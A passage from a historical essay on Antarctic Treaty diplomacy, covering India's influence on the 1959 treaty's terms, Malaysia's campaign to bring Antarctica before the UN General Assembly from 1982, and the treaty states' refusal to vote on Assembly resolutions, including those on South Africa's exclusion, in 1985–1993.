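| Peaceful use only | Article I: peaceful purposes only, no military measures | The United States, publicly from May 1958 |
| No atomic explosions (raised in 1956) | Article V: no nuclear explosions or disposal of radioactive waste | Argentina and other southern states |
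| No state to renounce its claims | Article IV: existing claims and rights preserved, new claims barred | The claimants and the United States |
| No harm to climate or natural conditions | No general rule; conservation of living resources left to later meetings | Southern states, as regards fallout |
| Agreement by all states through the General Assembly | Agreement by twelve states; no power for the Assembly | None of the twelve made it a condition |

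The nuclear ban offers the best test of India's influence because, according to *Cold Calculations*, India was the first state to suggest, in February 1956, a ban on nuclear tests and explosions in Antarctica. The study also reports that American officials privately assured India that they had no plans "at present" to test weapons there, though they doubted that such a limited assurance would satisfy India. India's 1958 memorandum did not mention nuclear explosions by name.

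Argentina, which had helped lead the campaign against India's 1956 request, made the demand in Washington. The twelve delegations agreed from the start that a rule of peaceful use would exclude weapons tests. On 19 October the Argentine delegate, Adolfo Scilingo, surprised them by proposing a ban on nuclear explosions "of any type", because fallout could endanger the southern hemisphere. The United States objected. Its Atomic Energy Commission was studying "peaceful nuclear explosions" for work such as digging canals and harbours, and the American delegation wanted to keep the right to use them in Antarctica, although the commission never developed a plan to do so.

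Britain, France and the Soviet Union at first took the American side, and Argentina withdrew its proposal the next day. But the southern states kept pressing the issue. Australia pointed out that winds from Antarctica would carry fallout to its cities. By mid-November Argentina was refusing to accept any treaty that did not deal satisfactorily with explosions. *Cold Calculations* gives even more weight to the Soviet Union's changes of position, which threatened to wreck the negotiations. The United States eventually gave way, and Article V was the last major point the conference settled.

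Concern about nuclear tests in Antarctica was already circulating in Argentina before India raised the subject. In early 1955, a year before India's first request, newspapers in Argentina, Brazil and Chile spread rumours of hydrogen bomb tests there. India may have helped to keep attention on the subject, but Argentina could get its way because it had a seat at the conference and could refuse to sign the treaty. India had made much the same case for three years, but it had no seat and no signature to withhold.

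The preamble is weak evidence of India's influence, because its wording is closer to Eisenhower's statement than to India's request. In it, the treaty's members say that Antarctica must not become "the scene or object of international discord" and refer to the interest of all mankind. India had asked that Antarctica not be used to "create or accentuate world tensions", while Eisenhower had used the phrases "object of political conflict" and "the benefit of all mankind". New Zealand, whose prime minister had once suggested UN trusteeship, drafted the preamble and may have been another source of its wording.

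The idea of leaving claims intact was even older. Chile had proposed freezing the dispute years before India's first request, and the U.S. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for the conference, made a freeze one of the conditions for signing. India offered to respect the claims to get a debate, while the negotiators at the conference needed the freeze because the claimants would not have signed without it.

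The threat of a UN debate may have made the twelve states more willing to settle. India's 1958 request cannot explain why they agreed to meet, because the United States had already sent the invitations and the Soviet Union had replied to the proposal. Worry that India would try again after 1956 may have helped, and American planners did expect another attempt. If so, India's efforts hastened an agreement outside the UN, which was not the influence India had wanted.

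India got almost nothing on the UN's role. The treaty refers to the Charter and encourages cooperation with the UN's specialised agencies, but it gives the General Assembly no part in making or reviewing the rules. According to the American position paper, the treaty had to give a "reasonable expectation" that states outside it would not act against its main provisions, and members should try to ensure this. The United States wanted other states to follow rules that twelve states had written, without the universal agreement India had sought.

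The position paper also called it essential to keep out countries with "a merely political interest in Antarctica", which is probably how Washington saw India. The final treaty was less restrictive, since any UN member could join and the research test applied only to voting. India could have joined without a vote from 1961, but it stayed outside until 1983.

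## Malaysia brings Antarctica to the General Assembly, 1982–1984

After India gave up, Antarctica stayed off the General Assembly's agenda for more than twenty years. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, revived the subject in a speech to the Assembly on 29 September 1982. He argued that uninhabited lands belonged to the international community, that the states claiming them should give them up, and that Antarctica needed a new international agreement. Malaysia had no station there and had not joined the treaty. Within fifteen months it had obtained an agenda item, a debate and a resolution, none of which India had obtained.

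### Why the subject returned

Five months before the speech, states had adopted the Law of the Sea Convention, which made the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. The negotiators had mostly avoided Antarctica, and Malaysia's delegate later complained that even the conference had been "muted" on it. Developing countries had won a share of the seabed, at least on paper, and Antarctica was an obvious place to try the common heritage argument again.

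In the First Committee's debate of November 1983, Malaysia's delegate, Zainal Abidin, also raised the prospect of oil and gas wealth. He cited an estimate of 45 billion barrels of oil and 115 trillion cubic feet of gas under the continental shelf of western Antarctica alone. Chile's delegate, Zegers, replied that explorers had so far detected only gas, in a few areas of the seabed, and that extracting any oil would be too difficult and costly for the present. He was probably right about the economics. But the consultative parties had begun talks on rules for mining in June 1982, three months before Mahathir's speech, and were holding them in private, so outsiders had little reason to be reassured.

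Krill, a small shrimp-like animal that whales, seals and penguins depend on for food, was already being fished commercially. Zainal Abidin said the catch had grown from about 145,000 tonnes in the 1978 season to more than 500,000. In *Antarctica*, the Bangladeshi scholar Kabir also mentions the Falklands war, which Britain and Argentina fought in 1982 some way north of the treaty area. He cites the head of Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, who thought the fighting had drawn people's attention to what the region might hold.

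### How Malaysia got the item onto the agenda

India had proposed its items alone, but Mahathir first took his case to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about a hundred mostly post-colonial states outside the Cold War alliances. He spoke at its New Delhi summit on 8 March 1983, and the leaders agreed that the UN should undertake a "comprehensive study" of Antarctica.

The summit's text was much milder than Mahathir's speech to the Assembly. The leaders copied the treaty preamble's language on peaceful use almost word for word. They added that the continent should be "accessible to all nations" and that any exploitation of its resources should benefit all mankind, but they did not call on the claimants to give anything up. The text may have been milder because the movement's members included Argentina, a claimant, and India, the host, which had already sent expeditions to Antarctica and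 joined the treaty five months later.

On 11 August, Jacobs and Omardin (1983) proposed the item for Malaysia and for Antigua and Barbuda in *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda*. Jacobs was the ambassador of Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state that had become independent less than two years earlier. In their memorandum, they quoted the New Delhi text and asked the Assembly to consider wider cooperation on Antarctica through the UN. They wanted the full Assembly to debate the item, but it went to the First Committee.

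The consultative parties agreed on a common reply within eight days. Australia's ambassador, Richard Woolcott, who chaired their group in New York, sent their position to the Secretary-General for circulation to all members (United Nations, *Letter dated 5 October 1983 from the Permanent Representative of Australia*, 1983). Delegates at the treaty's regular meeting in Canberra that September also had an informal note from Australia, *Discussion of Antarctica in the United Nations* (1983). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*, the United States and the Soviet Union, whose relations were otherwise very poor, sent representatives together to advise the Secretary-General to leave the treaty alone.

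Even so, the General Committee took up the item on 21 September, and the Assembly put it on the agenda two days later. The UN now had 158 members, twice as many as when Menon withdrew India's first request, so the Latin American votes that had mattered so much in 1956 counted for far less. A study was also hard to oppose, because it committed nobody to anything. Jacobs told the First Committee that the world might suspect "a sinister motive" if anyone tried to stop a debate on whether a study was needed.

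On 14 October, Berman wrote in a confidential letter from Britain's UN mission that a speech by Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Musa Hitam, contained contradictions "which we shall be able to exploit" (*Antarctica*, 1983). The New Zealanders wondered whether to reserve their rights at once, but Berman advised them to wait for the First Committee, where they could set the record straight.

### Claims from the colonial era

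Zainal Abidin told the committee that colonialism had taken barren lands as well as inhabited ones, and that Antarctica was the last reminder of that order. Malaysia and Antigua also questioned whether Europeans had discovered the continent. The August memorandum mentioned a Rarotongan legend in which a Polynesian reached it around AD 650, and Jacobs cited Greek and Maori ideas of a great southern land and old African folktales. Nobody could base a legal title on these stories, but they made the European discovery look less impressive.

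The claimants replied that the UN could not ignore their existing claims. Zegers said the treaty took account of these claims, including Chile's own, and of the positions of states that rejected them. New Zealand's delegate, Harland, said his country had exercised sovereignty around the Ross Sea since 1923.

The claims were legally easier to challenge than these replies suggested. Kabir cites the international lawyer Humphrey Waldock, who saw two serious obstacles to the historic claims of Argentina and Chile: Spain had no Antarctic title for them to inherit, and neither had shown any sign of sovereignty there after 1810. Kabir also shared the old American view that discovery alone did not give full title. But no court had ruled on the matter, and a majority in the Assembly could not cancel a valid title. The law of decolonisation was little help either, because it protects peoples under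 foreign rule and Antarctica had no such people.

The critics had a good argument against exclusive ownership. It is hard to see why an explorer's landing should give one country a permanent advantage over states that did not yet exist. The argument is weaker against the treaty, which froze the claims without confirming them and included two superpowers that recognised none. Zainal Abidin himself complimented the treaty's drafters on neutralising the dispute.

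### Rules made before most states existed

The UN had 82 members when the twelve signed the treaty and 159 by November 1984. Malaysia's delegate that year, Zain, pointed out that none of the new members had had a say in creating the system, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Fiftieth Meeting* (1984). Jacobs had been blunter in 1983, when he objected to the "arrogance" of a handful of countries that thought they could decide for everyone else.

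Harland answered that any UN member could join the treaty and that 28 states had done so, most recently China and India. Zegers said that the treaty's members had also responded to new developments by adopting recommendations and separate conventions on seals and marine life, without needing to amend the treaty.

A treaty does not lose its legal force because new states appear later. If it did, the same objection would apply to the UN Charter, which 51 states signed in 1945 and which gives five of them a permanent veto in the Security Council. The complaint is stronger as a matter of fairness, but then it is about the terms on which newcomers can take part now, since a state like Antigua and Barbuda was not yet independent in 1959 and could not have been invited to Washington.

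Malaysia was a less obvious example. Malaya, as it then was, had been independent and a UN member since 1957, so it missed the conference for the same reason as India. Sierra Leone's delegate, Koroma, said that the founders had in real terms excluded developing countries. This was too strong, since Argentina and Chile were founders, but South Africa was the only African founder and Japan the only Asian one.

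### Closed meetings

Jacobs said that the consultative parties had held all their regular meetings and their special meetings on marine life and minerals in secret, and had kept even their own citizens ignorant of what they decided. Zainal Abidin added that the parties had rejected cooperation with the UN's food and environment agencies and did not share information even with the treaty's non-voting members. Singapore's ambassador, Tommy Koh, was more sympathetic. He conceded to The Christian Science Monitor that the treaty had worked well, but asked why its members needed to meet in secret.

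The replies differed somewhat. Zegers denied any secrecy, saying that most of the documents were public and that anyone could read the parties' handbook of agreed measures in the UN library. He thought people had not been interested until recently. Harland admitted that the treaty states had perhaps done too little to explain themselves. He argued that all diplomacy needs some privacy, but said the parties were considering how to open up their meetings. Non-voting members had attended a meeting for the first time two months earlier, in Canberra.

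No general rule of international law obliges governments to negotiate in public, and Jacobs exaggerated the secrecy, because outsiders could read about many of the measures the parties had adopted. But outsiders could not see how the parties had reached their decisions or what was coming next, which mattered most in the mining talks. This secrecy was probably the critics' best complaint, and Harland immediately conceded part of it.

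In 1984 Malaysia itself proposed a UN committee on Antarctica that would often discuss specific issues "privately and informally". This was a sensible way to look for a compromise, but it was close to Harland's defence of confidentiality.

### Votes for states that could afford research

Zainal Abidin said that most states would find it very hard to accept "accession without representation". Kabir reports that West Germany had spent 140 million US dollars on Antarctic research in four years, far more than the Czech station later cost.

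Zegers called the two classes of member "degrees of participation, with equal opportunities for all". He noted that Uruguay, Peru and China had taken part in Chilean activities in Antarctica, so a government could gain experience there before it built a station. Harland argued, more convincingly, that it made sense for states with scientific programmes on the continent to have a larger role, because they take on practical, financial and legal responsibilities and must constantly consult the others working there. Both delegates pointed out that Brazil and India had just gained votes.

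States are free to write conditions like these into a treaty, and those that dislike them can stay out. Whether the conditions were fair is harder to say, and Zain's 1984 speech helps more with that question than anything in the first debate. He was willing to consider the argument that experience entitled the consultative parties to decide about research, the environment and even security, but he did not see what special expertise they had in sharing the proceeds of mining. Harland's reasoning supports letting the consultative parties decide how to run stations or protect the wildlife near them, but it gives them no better right than other governments to decide who profits from oil.

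The treaty's non-voting members were divided. China's delegate, Qian Jiadong, thought the treaty placed "undue restrictions" on some countries, especially developing ones, and said that both members and outsiders criticised this. East Germany's delegate, Meissner, defended the treaty. His country still had no vote, although its scientists had worked in the region for more than twenty years, but he cared more about keeping the continent demilitarised.

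The critics sometimes got the membership wrong, so the treaty states had some reason to complain of being misunderstood. Jacobs said that fourteen states managed Antarctica and that Poland, West Germany and India had all gained votes in 1981. Only West Germany gained its vote that year. Poland had gained its vote in 1977, and India gained its vote together with Brazil on 12 September 1983, which brought the total to sixteen. Woolcott gave that date for two admissions in the letter that the United Nations circulated. Jacobs also left Brazil out of the voting members and omitted Denmark, the Netherlands and Romania from his list of states that had joined the treaty. Kabir made a more serious mistake by treating the research test as a condition for joining, when it applies only to voting.

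### Common heritage and who should profit

Mahathir's 1982 speech came close to calling Antarctica the common heritage of mankind, but Malaysia took more than a year to apply the phrase to Antarctica in the Assembly. Neither the New Delhi leaders' passage on Antarctica nor Jacobs and Omardin's request used it. Early in October 1983 The Christian Science Monitor reported that Malaysia and most other developing countries did not claim that Antarctica was the common heritage of mankind. In mid-October Berman thought that Musa Hitam had "back-pedalled almost entirely" on the claimants' sovereignty from what Zainal Abidin had said in the General Committee in September.

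Malaysia's position changed again on 28 November, when Zainal Abidin told the First Committee that any future design for Antarctica should consider the "common heritage approach", which the Maltese ambassador Arvid Pardo had pioneered for the seabed. Malaysia seems to have adopted this language publicly between early October and late November 1983. It may have waited until the item was safely on the agenda. But Zainal Abidin asked only for a study and said that Malaysia was not prejudging anything.

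He also invoked Walter Nash's old idea of UN control. Harland thanked him for the mention and pointed out that Nash had played an active part in negotiating the treaty.

Egypt's delegate, Khalil, went further than Malaysia and said that the UN had already decided to treat regions untouched by man as common heritage. It had adopted no such general rule. The critics relied on three agreements, each of which covered a particular area and bound only the states that joined it:

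- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", which is vaguer than common heritage.
- The Moon Agreement of 1979 does use the phrase, but by Jacobs's own count only eleven states had signed it and four had ratified it.
- The Law of the Sea Convention uses it only for the seabed, and did not come into force until 1994.

Zegers called the comparison with these areas mistaken, because Antarctica was not a "legal void". People had worked there for generations, some states claimed territory, and a treaty was already in force. These facts are a good reason not to apply the seabed rules automatically, but they prove less than he suggested. One large sector of the continent is unclaimed, most states had never recognised any of the claims, and 130 UN members were outside the treaty.

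The treaty states made two arguments about Antarctica's potential mineral wealth. The Christian Science Monitor reported that they wanted countries that had invested in Antarctic science to count as "pioneer investors" and to profit more than latecomers. In the committee, Harland argued more mildly that nobody knew whether Antarctica had minerals worth mining, and that agreeing on rules in advance would prevent a scramble. He added that other states would be able to join the minerals agreement, and that the parties had promised in 1981 not to prejudice the interests of all mankind.

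In 1984 Zain rejected the claim that the parties were acting as trustees for mankind, replying that "trustees cannot be self-appointed" and should have no material interest in the property they look after. This is a strong objection, especially to governments that also expected a reward for their investment. The parties could have answered it by giving up any special share, but then they would have had little reason to invest.

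The critics tended not to separate the claim to a say in how Antarctica is treated from the claim to a share of the profits from its minerals. Every country has some claim to a say because every country may suffer if the ice melts or the krill disappear. The claim to a share of the profits needs a different argument, for instance that nobody made the minerals and so nobody has a special right to them. Even on that view, a state that paid to find and extract them would deserve something in return.

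Antigua's 1984 plan took account of both claims. Jacobs proposed to keep the treaty and set up an authority under it, in which the consultative parties would sit with representatives of every region of the world. The authority would tax fishing and later mining. Part of the revenue would pay for the upkeep of the Antarctic environment, and the rest would fund loans to developed countries and cheaper loans and grants to poorer ones. In written proposals, which the United Nations published that year, Antigua also asked the treaty states to stop their mining talks until a new body existed.

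This scheme was more practical than a UN takeover, which Jacobs said he was not naive enough to expect. The companies doing the work could keep their after-tax profits, and the ban on military activity would stay. But the consultative parties would have had to give up exclusive control and pay a new tax, and would have gained little beyond better relations with the critics.

### Peace and the risk of reopening the treaty

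The consultative parties argued mainly that change was dangerous. They wrote in their letter that revising or replacing the treaty "would undermine" international law and order in Antarctica, and that this could lead to an arms race and new territorial claims. Woolcott repeated most of the letter in the First Committee but softened "would undermine" to "could undermine". He kept the claim that it was unrealistic to expect agreement on anything better in the present state of world affairs. This was a reasonable judgement in 1983, when relations between the superpowers were at a low point.

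The treaty's record supported them. Harland noted that its members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had faithfully observed it for more than twenty years. Zegers said that members had sat at the same table even when they fought each other elsewhere. He presumably meant Britain and Argentina, which had been at war over the Falklands seventeen months before.

Malaysia and Antigua accepted nearly all of this. Jacobs denied that he wanted to tear up the treaty, and Zain later acknowledged its success in keeping the peace, promoting research and, with some reservations, protecting the environment. The main disagreement was over whether a UN study threatened that success. A study could not change the treaty, so it posed little direct risk. But the treaty states had some grounds for suspicion, because Zainal Abidin ended his speech by asking the UN to explore a representative regime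 "beyond the Antarctic Treaty".

Zainal Abidin appealed to the fear of conflict too. He argued that if mining became feasible, the claimants might assert their rights more aggressively when the treaty came up for review in 1991. Harland replied that the treaty did not expire then and that a review was optional. Harland was right about the text, but Zainal Abidin's worry did not depend on the treaty expiring.

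The parties never properly explained why extending the vote to more states would start an arms race. Their warning makes most sense as a defence of the military ban and of Article IV, which freezes territorial claims. Antigua's proposal kept the military ban and left the treaty as the basis for running the continent.

Woolcott also stressed that the treaty was based on the UN Charter and promoted its purposes. This was true, and Zegers listed several UN agencies with which the treaty's members could cooperate. But the critics wanted the members to answer to the UN for their decisions, which sharing the Charter's aims did not require them to do.

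### Whether the treaty could bind outsiders

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Woolcott was therefore right that only the members could revise the Antarctic Treaty, and Kabir was right that nothing in it formally barred an outside state from making a new claim.

Jacobs's complaint that the parties made decisions for everyone was therefore wrong as a description of the law. Malaysia could lawfully have ignored all their recommendations. But it could not easily have sent a mining expedition, and almost all the states that could were parties to the treaty. In practice, the parties' rules determined what happened in Antarctica, and outsiders had to live with the effects on the climate and fish stocks.

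A treaty rule can also bind outsiders by becoming customary law, which happens when states generally follow it and accept it as binding. Zegers came close to this argument when he said that states and international bodies had given the treaty system their "tacit acceptance". He may have been right about peaceful use, which the critics also supported, but the argument is much harder to make for the voting rules. Silence can count as acceptance only when a state has reason to object and does not, and from 1983 a number of states were objecting in public. Even without changing any rule, the debate made it harder to claim that the rest of the world had agreed to be governed this way.

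Zain raised the central question in 1984 when he asked who had given the consultative parties the exclusive right to decide, "and by what authority?" The treaty states had mostly answered that their system worked. This was a good reason to tolerate the system, and perhaps some evidence that they were fit to run it. But Zain was asking about legitimacy, and a good record alone does not give a government the right to rule others.

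### The resolution and the Secretary-General's study

*The United Nations and Antarctica* (Beck, 1984) reports that the First Committee discussed Antarctica for nine hours in 1983. The United Nations' *Draft resolution* (1983) had eight sponsors: Antigua and Barbuda, Malaysia, Bangladesh, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand. None of them was a party to the treaty. The Assembly adopted the resolution unanimously on 15 December and asked the Secretary-General to report on "all aspects of Antarctica" by its next session. Antigua acknowledged in its speech to the Assembly the following year (*Antigua and Barbuda*) that the resolution did not take up the demand to exclude South Africa.

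Both sides could vote for a study because each expected to benefit from it. Malaysia wanted to learn about the treaty's failures as well as its achievements. New Zealand's prime minister had told the Assembly in October that he assumed the purpose of any study would be to reinforce the treaty.

The Secretary-General's staff finished the main part of the United Nations' *Study requested under General Assembly resolution 38/77* (1984) on 31 October 1984. It covers Antarctica's physical, legal, political, economic and scientific aspects in 116 pages. A second part, in several volumes, contains the views of governments. According to the United Nations, 54 governments, about a third of the membership, had replied by 29 October, which suggests that the question was not a priority for most states.

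On the disputed questions, the study reported what governments thought and recommended neither replacing the treaty nor leaving it alone. The United Nations was careful even about small details. Its *Question of Antarctica* (1984), a list of corrections issued on 26 November, changed a count of 41 delegations to 40 and reworded a sentence on what "several States" thought about the mining talks. This caution is easy to understand, because an official who took sides would have angered either the two superpowers or much of the Non-Aligned Movement.

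Without a recommendation, Malaysia had to propose the next step itself. It suggested the UN committee, which would have brought together consultative parties, non-voting members and states outside the treaty for detailed talks. Zain thought the idea "modest and sensible", but opponents argued mainly that the treaty system worked well and could correct its own faults. On 28 November, the first day of the new debate, he announced that Malaysia would not press the proposal for the time being.

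Positions had barely changed in a year. *The United Nations' Study on Antarctica, 1984* describes views in the First Committee as polarised for and against the treaty system, and says the resulting resolution did little more than postpone any decision for another year. Malaysia had kept Antarctica on the agenda by making very modest requests, which had so far produced mainly information.

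## The General Assembly votes and the treaty states' refusal to take part, 1985–1993

In 1983 and 1984 the General Assembly adopted its Antarctic resolutions by consensus, so either side could block a text. On 2 December 1985 Malaysia and its allies took three drafts to a vote in the First Committee without the treaty states' agreement. Each passed with about 80 votes in favour and none against, while most of the treaty's members answered "not participating". Much the same happened every autumn until 1993.

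### How agreement broke down

Malaysia's delegate, Zain, had negotiated at length with Woolcott, the Australian ambassador who spoke for the consultative parties. According to the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 55th Meeting* (1985), Zain called their remaining differences "quite small, but also, we must acknowledge, quite significant". Woolcott had proposed a compromise text that his own group found difficult, and he withdrew it only on the day of the vote. Woolcott blamed the other side for abandoning consensus, but Zain had already said that Malaysia had not gone back to the stronger position it held when the talks began.

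Both men had a reasonable argument, but consensus suited the treaty states much better. They were 32 of the Assembly's 159 members and could easily lose a vote, but no text could pass by consensus without them. Malaysia had a majority but had never used it. It had accepted consensus for two years, and in that time had obtained one study and a postponement.

The African states' draft called for South Africa's exclusion from the treaty's meetings. This was harder to compromise on than a request for information, which negotiators could weaken, because South Africa would either keep its seat or lose it.

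The tone of the debate had also worsened. According to the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 53rd Meeting* (1985), Britain's delegate, Heap, said that a treaty made by sovereign states was "under attack". He argued that the ban on military activity could not survive without the rest of the treaty. The twelve founders had demilitarised Antarctica because they feared their own dispute over territory, and Article IV kept that dispute from reopening. Heap explained the danger better than the consultative parties had in 1983, though his argument bears much more on the territorial claims than on who gets a vote.

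Heap was less convincing about the voting rules. He said that the only real right reserved for consultative parties was to inspect stations, but they alone could also vote on new measures, including the mining rules they were then negotiating. He added that critics unwilling to take on the political or economic burden of going through the treaty's "open door" were not sufficiently interested in Antarctica, and that others should weigh their views accordingly. Nepal's delegate, Josse, said at the same meeting that most UN members, including Nepal, would find it almost impossible ever to qualify as consultative parties.

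### What the majority asked for

Malaysia's draft asked the Secretary-General to expand his 1984 study to cover what the consultative parties told the UN about their activities and discussions, how far UN agencies and other international bodies were involved in the treaty system, and what the Law of the Sea Convention meant for the Southern Ocean.

Heap replied that anyone who wanted information only had to ask. The Secretary-General already received the reports of the regular consultative meetings and had about twenty feet of shelves filled with British scientific papers, the oldest from 1925. Only the minerals talks were confidential, and Heap considered that normal for a delicate negotiation. He was probably right that the scientific information was available, but outsiders most wanted to know about the minerals talks.

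The requested study of the Law of the Sea Convention could hardly avoid the dispute over claims to Antarctica, even though Zain asked the Secretary-General to take those claims into account. Zain said that by "Southern Ocean" he also meant the continental shelf and the ocean floor. A coastal state has rights over its own shelf, and the common heritage principle applies only beyond it. If nobody owned Antarctica, there would be no coastal state, and one could argue that the common heritage began at the shore.

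Pakistan's delegate, Saeed, introduced the draft on minerals. It invited the consultative parties to inform the Secretary-General about their negotiations and set out principles for any future mining, including international management, fair sharing of the benefits and the "non-appropriation" of resources. The seven claimants could hardly endorse non-appropriation without weakening their own territorial claims.

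The Assembly asked for more in each of the next two years. In 1986 it asked the consultative parties to keep the Secretary-General fully informed on all aspects of Antarctica, so that the UN could be the central store of such information, according to the United Nations. In 1987 it called on them to invite him or his representative to all their meetings, including the minerals negotiations, and to impose a moratorium on those negotiations, according to the UN summary of the resolution.

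A UN presence would have been the easiest of these demands to grant, since an observer has no vote and the treaty's non-voting members were already attending meetings. But the Assembly also wanted the Secretary-General to report back on what he found, which would have come close to making the parties accountable to the UN. The moratorium was a much bigger demand, and the parties ignored it and finished the minerals convention in 1988.

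### The counts

The table gives the three committee votes of 1985 and some later votes in the full Assembly. The 1987 figures come from *No consensus on Antarctica*, and the other Assembly figures come from the United Nations voting records. In the last column, "announced" counts delegations that declared they were not participating, while "no vote" counts every member that did not vote, including absent members.

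| Year and body | Resolution | Main demand | For | Against | Abstaining | Not participating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, First Committee | Draft of 40/156 A | Expanded UN study | 80 | 0 | 9 | 35 announced |
| 1985, First Committee | Draft of 40/156 B | Information on minerals talks; shared benefits | 78 | 0 | 10 | 35 announced |
| 1985, First Committee | Draft of 40/156 C | Exclusion of South Africa | 81 | 0 | 9 | 36 announced |
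| 1985, Assembly | 40/156 A | Expanded UN study | 96 | 0 | 11 | 52 no vote |
| 1987, Assembly | 42/46 A | Exclusion of South Africa | 122 | 0 | 9 | 24 announced |
| 1987, Assembly | 42/46 B | UN presence at meetings; halt to minerals talks | 100 | 0 | 10 | 49 no vote |
| 1990, Assembly | 45/78 A | General text on Antarctica | 98 | 0 | 7 | 54 no vote |
| 1991, Assembly | 46/41 A | General text on Antarctica | 94 | 0 | 7 | 65 no vote |

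In 1985, 35 delegations refused to vote on Malaysia's draft in committee, and 26 of them were parties to the treaty. These included 16 of the 18 consultative parties, among them India, which had itself twice tried to bring Antarctica before the Assembly. The other two consultative parties were China, which abstained, and South Africa, which the Assembly had suspended from its work. Ten of the 14 non-consultative parties also refused to vote, although the treaty gave them no vote of their own to protect. Italy's delegate, speaking for six of them, said they were doing so "exceptionally".

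Peru and Romania, both non-consultative parties, voted for the draft. Peru's delegate said the draft only developed and updated information and did not interfere with the treaty. The nine states outside the treaty that refused to take part included Byelorussia and Ukraine, which were Soviet republics with their own UN seats, and several states that joined the treaty a few years later, such as Colombia, Ecuador and Greece.

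By 1990 this small split had closed. The United Nations record for that year lists no vote of any kind on the general text from China, Peru, Romania or any other treaty member. Malaysia's side had 98 votes, only two more than on the study resolution of 1985. After five years of campaigning, Malaysia had kept its majority but had not won over any of the states that ran Antarctica.

### South Africa

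South Africa was one of the twelve original signatories, so it had a permanent vote under the treaty and could block any decision. Its white minority government practised apartheid, a system of laws that separated people by race and denied the black majority political rights. The General Assembly had barred South Africa's delegates since 1974, but they attended Antarctic meetings as equals of the American, Russian, Indian and Chinese delegates.

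Burundi's delegate, Bwakira, introduced the 1985 draft for the African states. He said they wanted the consultative parties to expel South Africa, whose government defied UN resolutions and international law, and did not intend to attack the treaty itself. Nigeria's delegate, Mgbokwere, reminded the consultative parties that they claimed to act in accordance with the UN Charter. He mentioned South Africa's illegal occupation of Namibia and its raids on neighbouring capitals, and said he failed to see how Nigeria's "good friends" could keep company with such a regime.

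The issue of South Africa brought Malaysia a great deal of support. African states cast 42 of the 80 votes for Malaysia's own draft on the UN study. They also had another reason to vote for it, since their leaders had declared Antarctica the common heritage of mankind at a summit in July 1985. But few African governments had any practical interest in the continent, and many strongly wanted to isolate Pretoria. South Africa was also the treaty's only African member, which made it easy to portray the treaty as a relic of white rule.

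Even so, excluding South Africa would not have given any other African state a vote in Antarctica. Not every African government supported the demand. Botswana, Ivory Coast and Lesotho voted for Malaysia's draft but announced that they would not take part in the vote on South Africa, while Malawi and Swaziland abstained. Lesotho is surrounded by South Africa, and all five states except Ivory Coast depended heavily on the South African economy, which probably explains their caution.

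The treaty states had a legal reason not to expel South Africa. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member and names South Africa among those entitled to attend the consultative meetings. Changing that would have required an amendment, which South Africa could have vetoed. The other states could have stopped inviting South Africa, but that would have broken the treaty, and Heap had just based Britain's whole case on the duty to keep treaties.

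New Zealand's delegate, Mansfield, gave a practical reason. According to the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 50th Meeting* (1985), he argued that the treaty "contained" South Africa by requiring it to go to Antarctica unarmed, test no nuclear weapons there and accept inspections. This argument deserved to be taken seriously, since South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, disclosed in 1993 that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs.

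Mansfield's argument did not fully address the African draft, which asked only that South Africa be excluded from the consultative meetings. South Africa could in principle have lost its seat and remained bound by the treaty, though it might well have stopped cooperating, especially with inspections, if the other treaty states no longer honoured its rights.

The consultative parties probably also worried that if a majority could exclude one government for its conduct elsewhere, other members could be next. They included the two superpowers, as well as Britain and Argentina, which had recently been at war, and their system depended on keeping such quarrels out of Antarctic meetings. This was a fair argument for keeping the treaty together, but it did nothing for people living under apartheid.

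Treaty members from the developing world did not vote as a bloc. In 1985 China, India and Peru voted for South Africa's exclusion, as did communist Romania. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay refused to take part. China's delegate, Huang Jiahua, said his government supported both the African struggle against apartheid and the treaty. Woolcott had announced beforehand that one or two delegations might depart from the group's position on this vote, and said that doing so would not affect their views of how the treaty worked.

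More treaty members later voted with the African states. In a joint reply that the United Nations published in 1987, the treaty parties said that "a number" of them had voted for the previous year's resolution on South Africa, and that this did not change their preference for consensus. Others had not taken part in the vote, but said that they abhorred apartheid too. By 1987 the demand to exclude South Africa had 122 votes, compared with 100 for the resolution on the minerals talks. It divided the treaty group more than the Assembly's other demands did, but South Africa kept its seat.

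The dispute ended because the African states no longer had a reason to demand South Africa's exclusion. South Africa held its first election open to all races in April 1994, and its new government returned to the General Assembly in June. Beck's *The United Nations and Antarctica, 1994* reports that the Assembly adopted its Antarctic resolution without a vote that December.

### Why refusing to vote worked

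The resolutions were not binding. The states that wanted change had enough votes to pass them, but the treaty states had nearly all the stations, ships and scientific data. The Secretary-General could not get documents they withheld or attend their meetings without an invitation. Supporters of the resolutions could have tried to set up a rival authority, but it would have had nothing to administer without the treaty states.

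The seabed declaration of 1970 was not binding either, but it led to a treaty. Its supporters included the United States, one of the few countries able to develop deep-sea mining. Malaysia's resolution of 1985 lacked comparable support, since no state with a station in Antarctica backed it.

These facts would have protected the treaty states however they voted, so they don't explain why those states refused to vote instead of voting against the resolutions. Tim Eggar, a British foreign office minister, told the House of Commons in January 1986 that not participating was an "unusual step" to register disapproval, according to the UK Parliament record. He said all the consultative parties saw each resolution as a possible threat to the treaty system. This was an overstatement, since China and India had voted for one of the resolutions.

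Refusing to vote had several advantages over voting no. A vote against would have implied that the Assembly was entitled to settle the matter, and Mansfield had told the committee that the reality of sovereignty "is not based on a vote among States". It would also have shown how small the treaty group was and, on South Africa, would have looked like a defence of apartheid. Governments as different as the American, Soviet and Indian ones also probably found it easier to stay out together than to agree on reasons for opposing each text.

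An abstention would have been too mild, and absence could have passed for indifference, so Woolcott asked for roll-call votes to put on record which states had refused to take part. Announcing the refusal also had some legal value, because it made it harder for anyone to cite the treaty states' silence later as acceptance of the principle that Antarctica's resources belonged to everyone.

### What it cost

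Refusing to vote made the treaty states look arrogant when critics already accused them of running a private club. NZPA-Reuter's *All should benefit from Ice—U.N* reported that the Assembly had passed the 1985 resolution on resources by 92 votes to none, and that people regarded the treaty states' refusal as "an expression of disdain".

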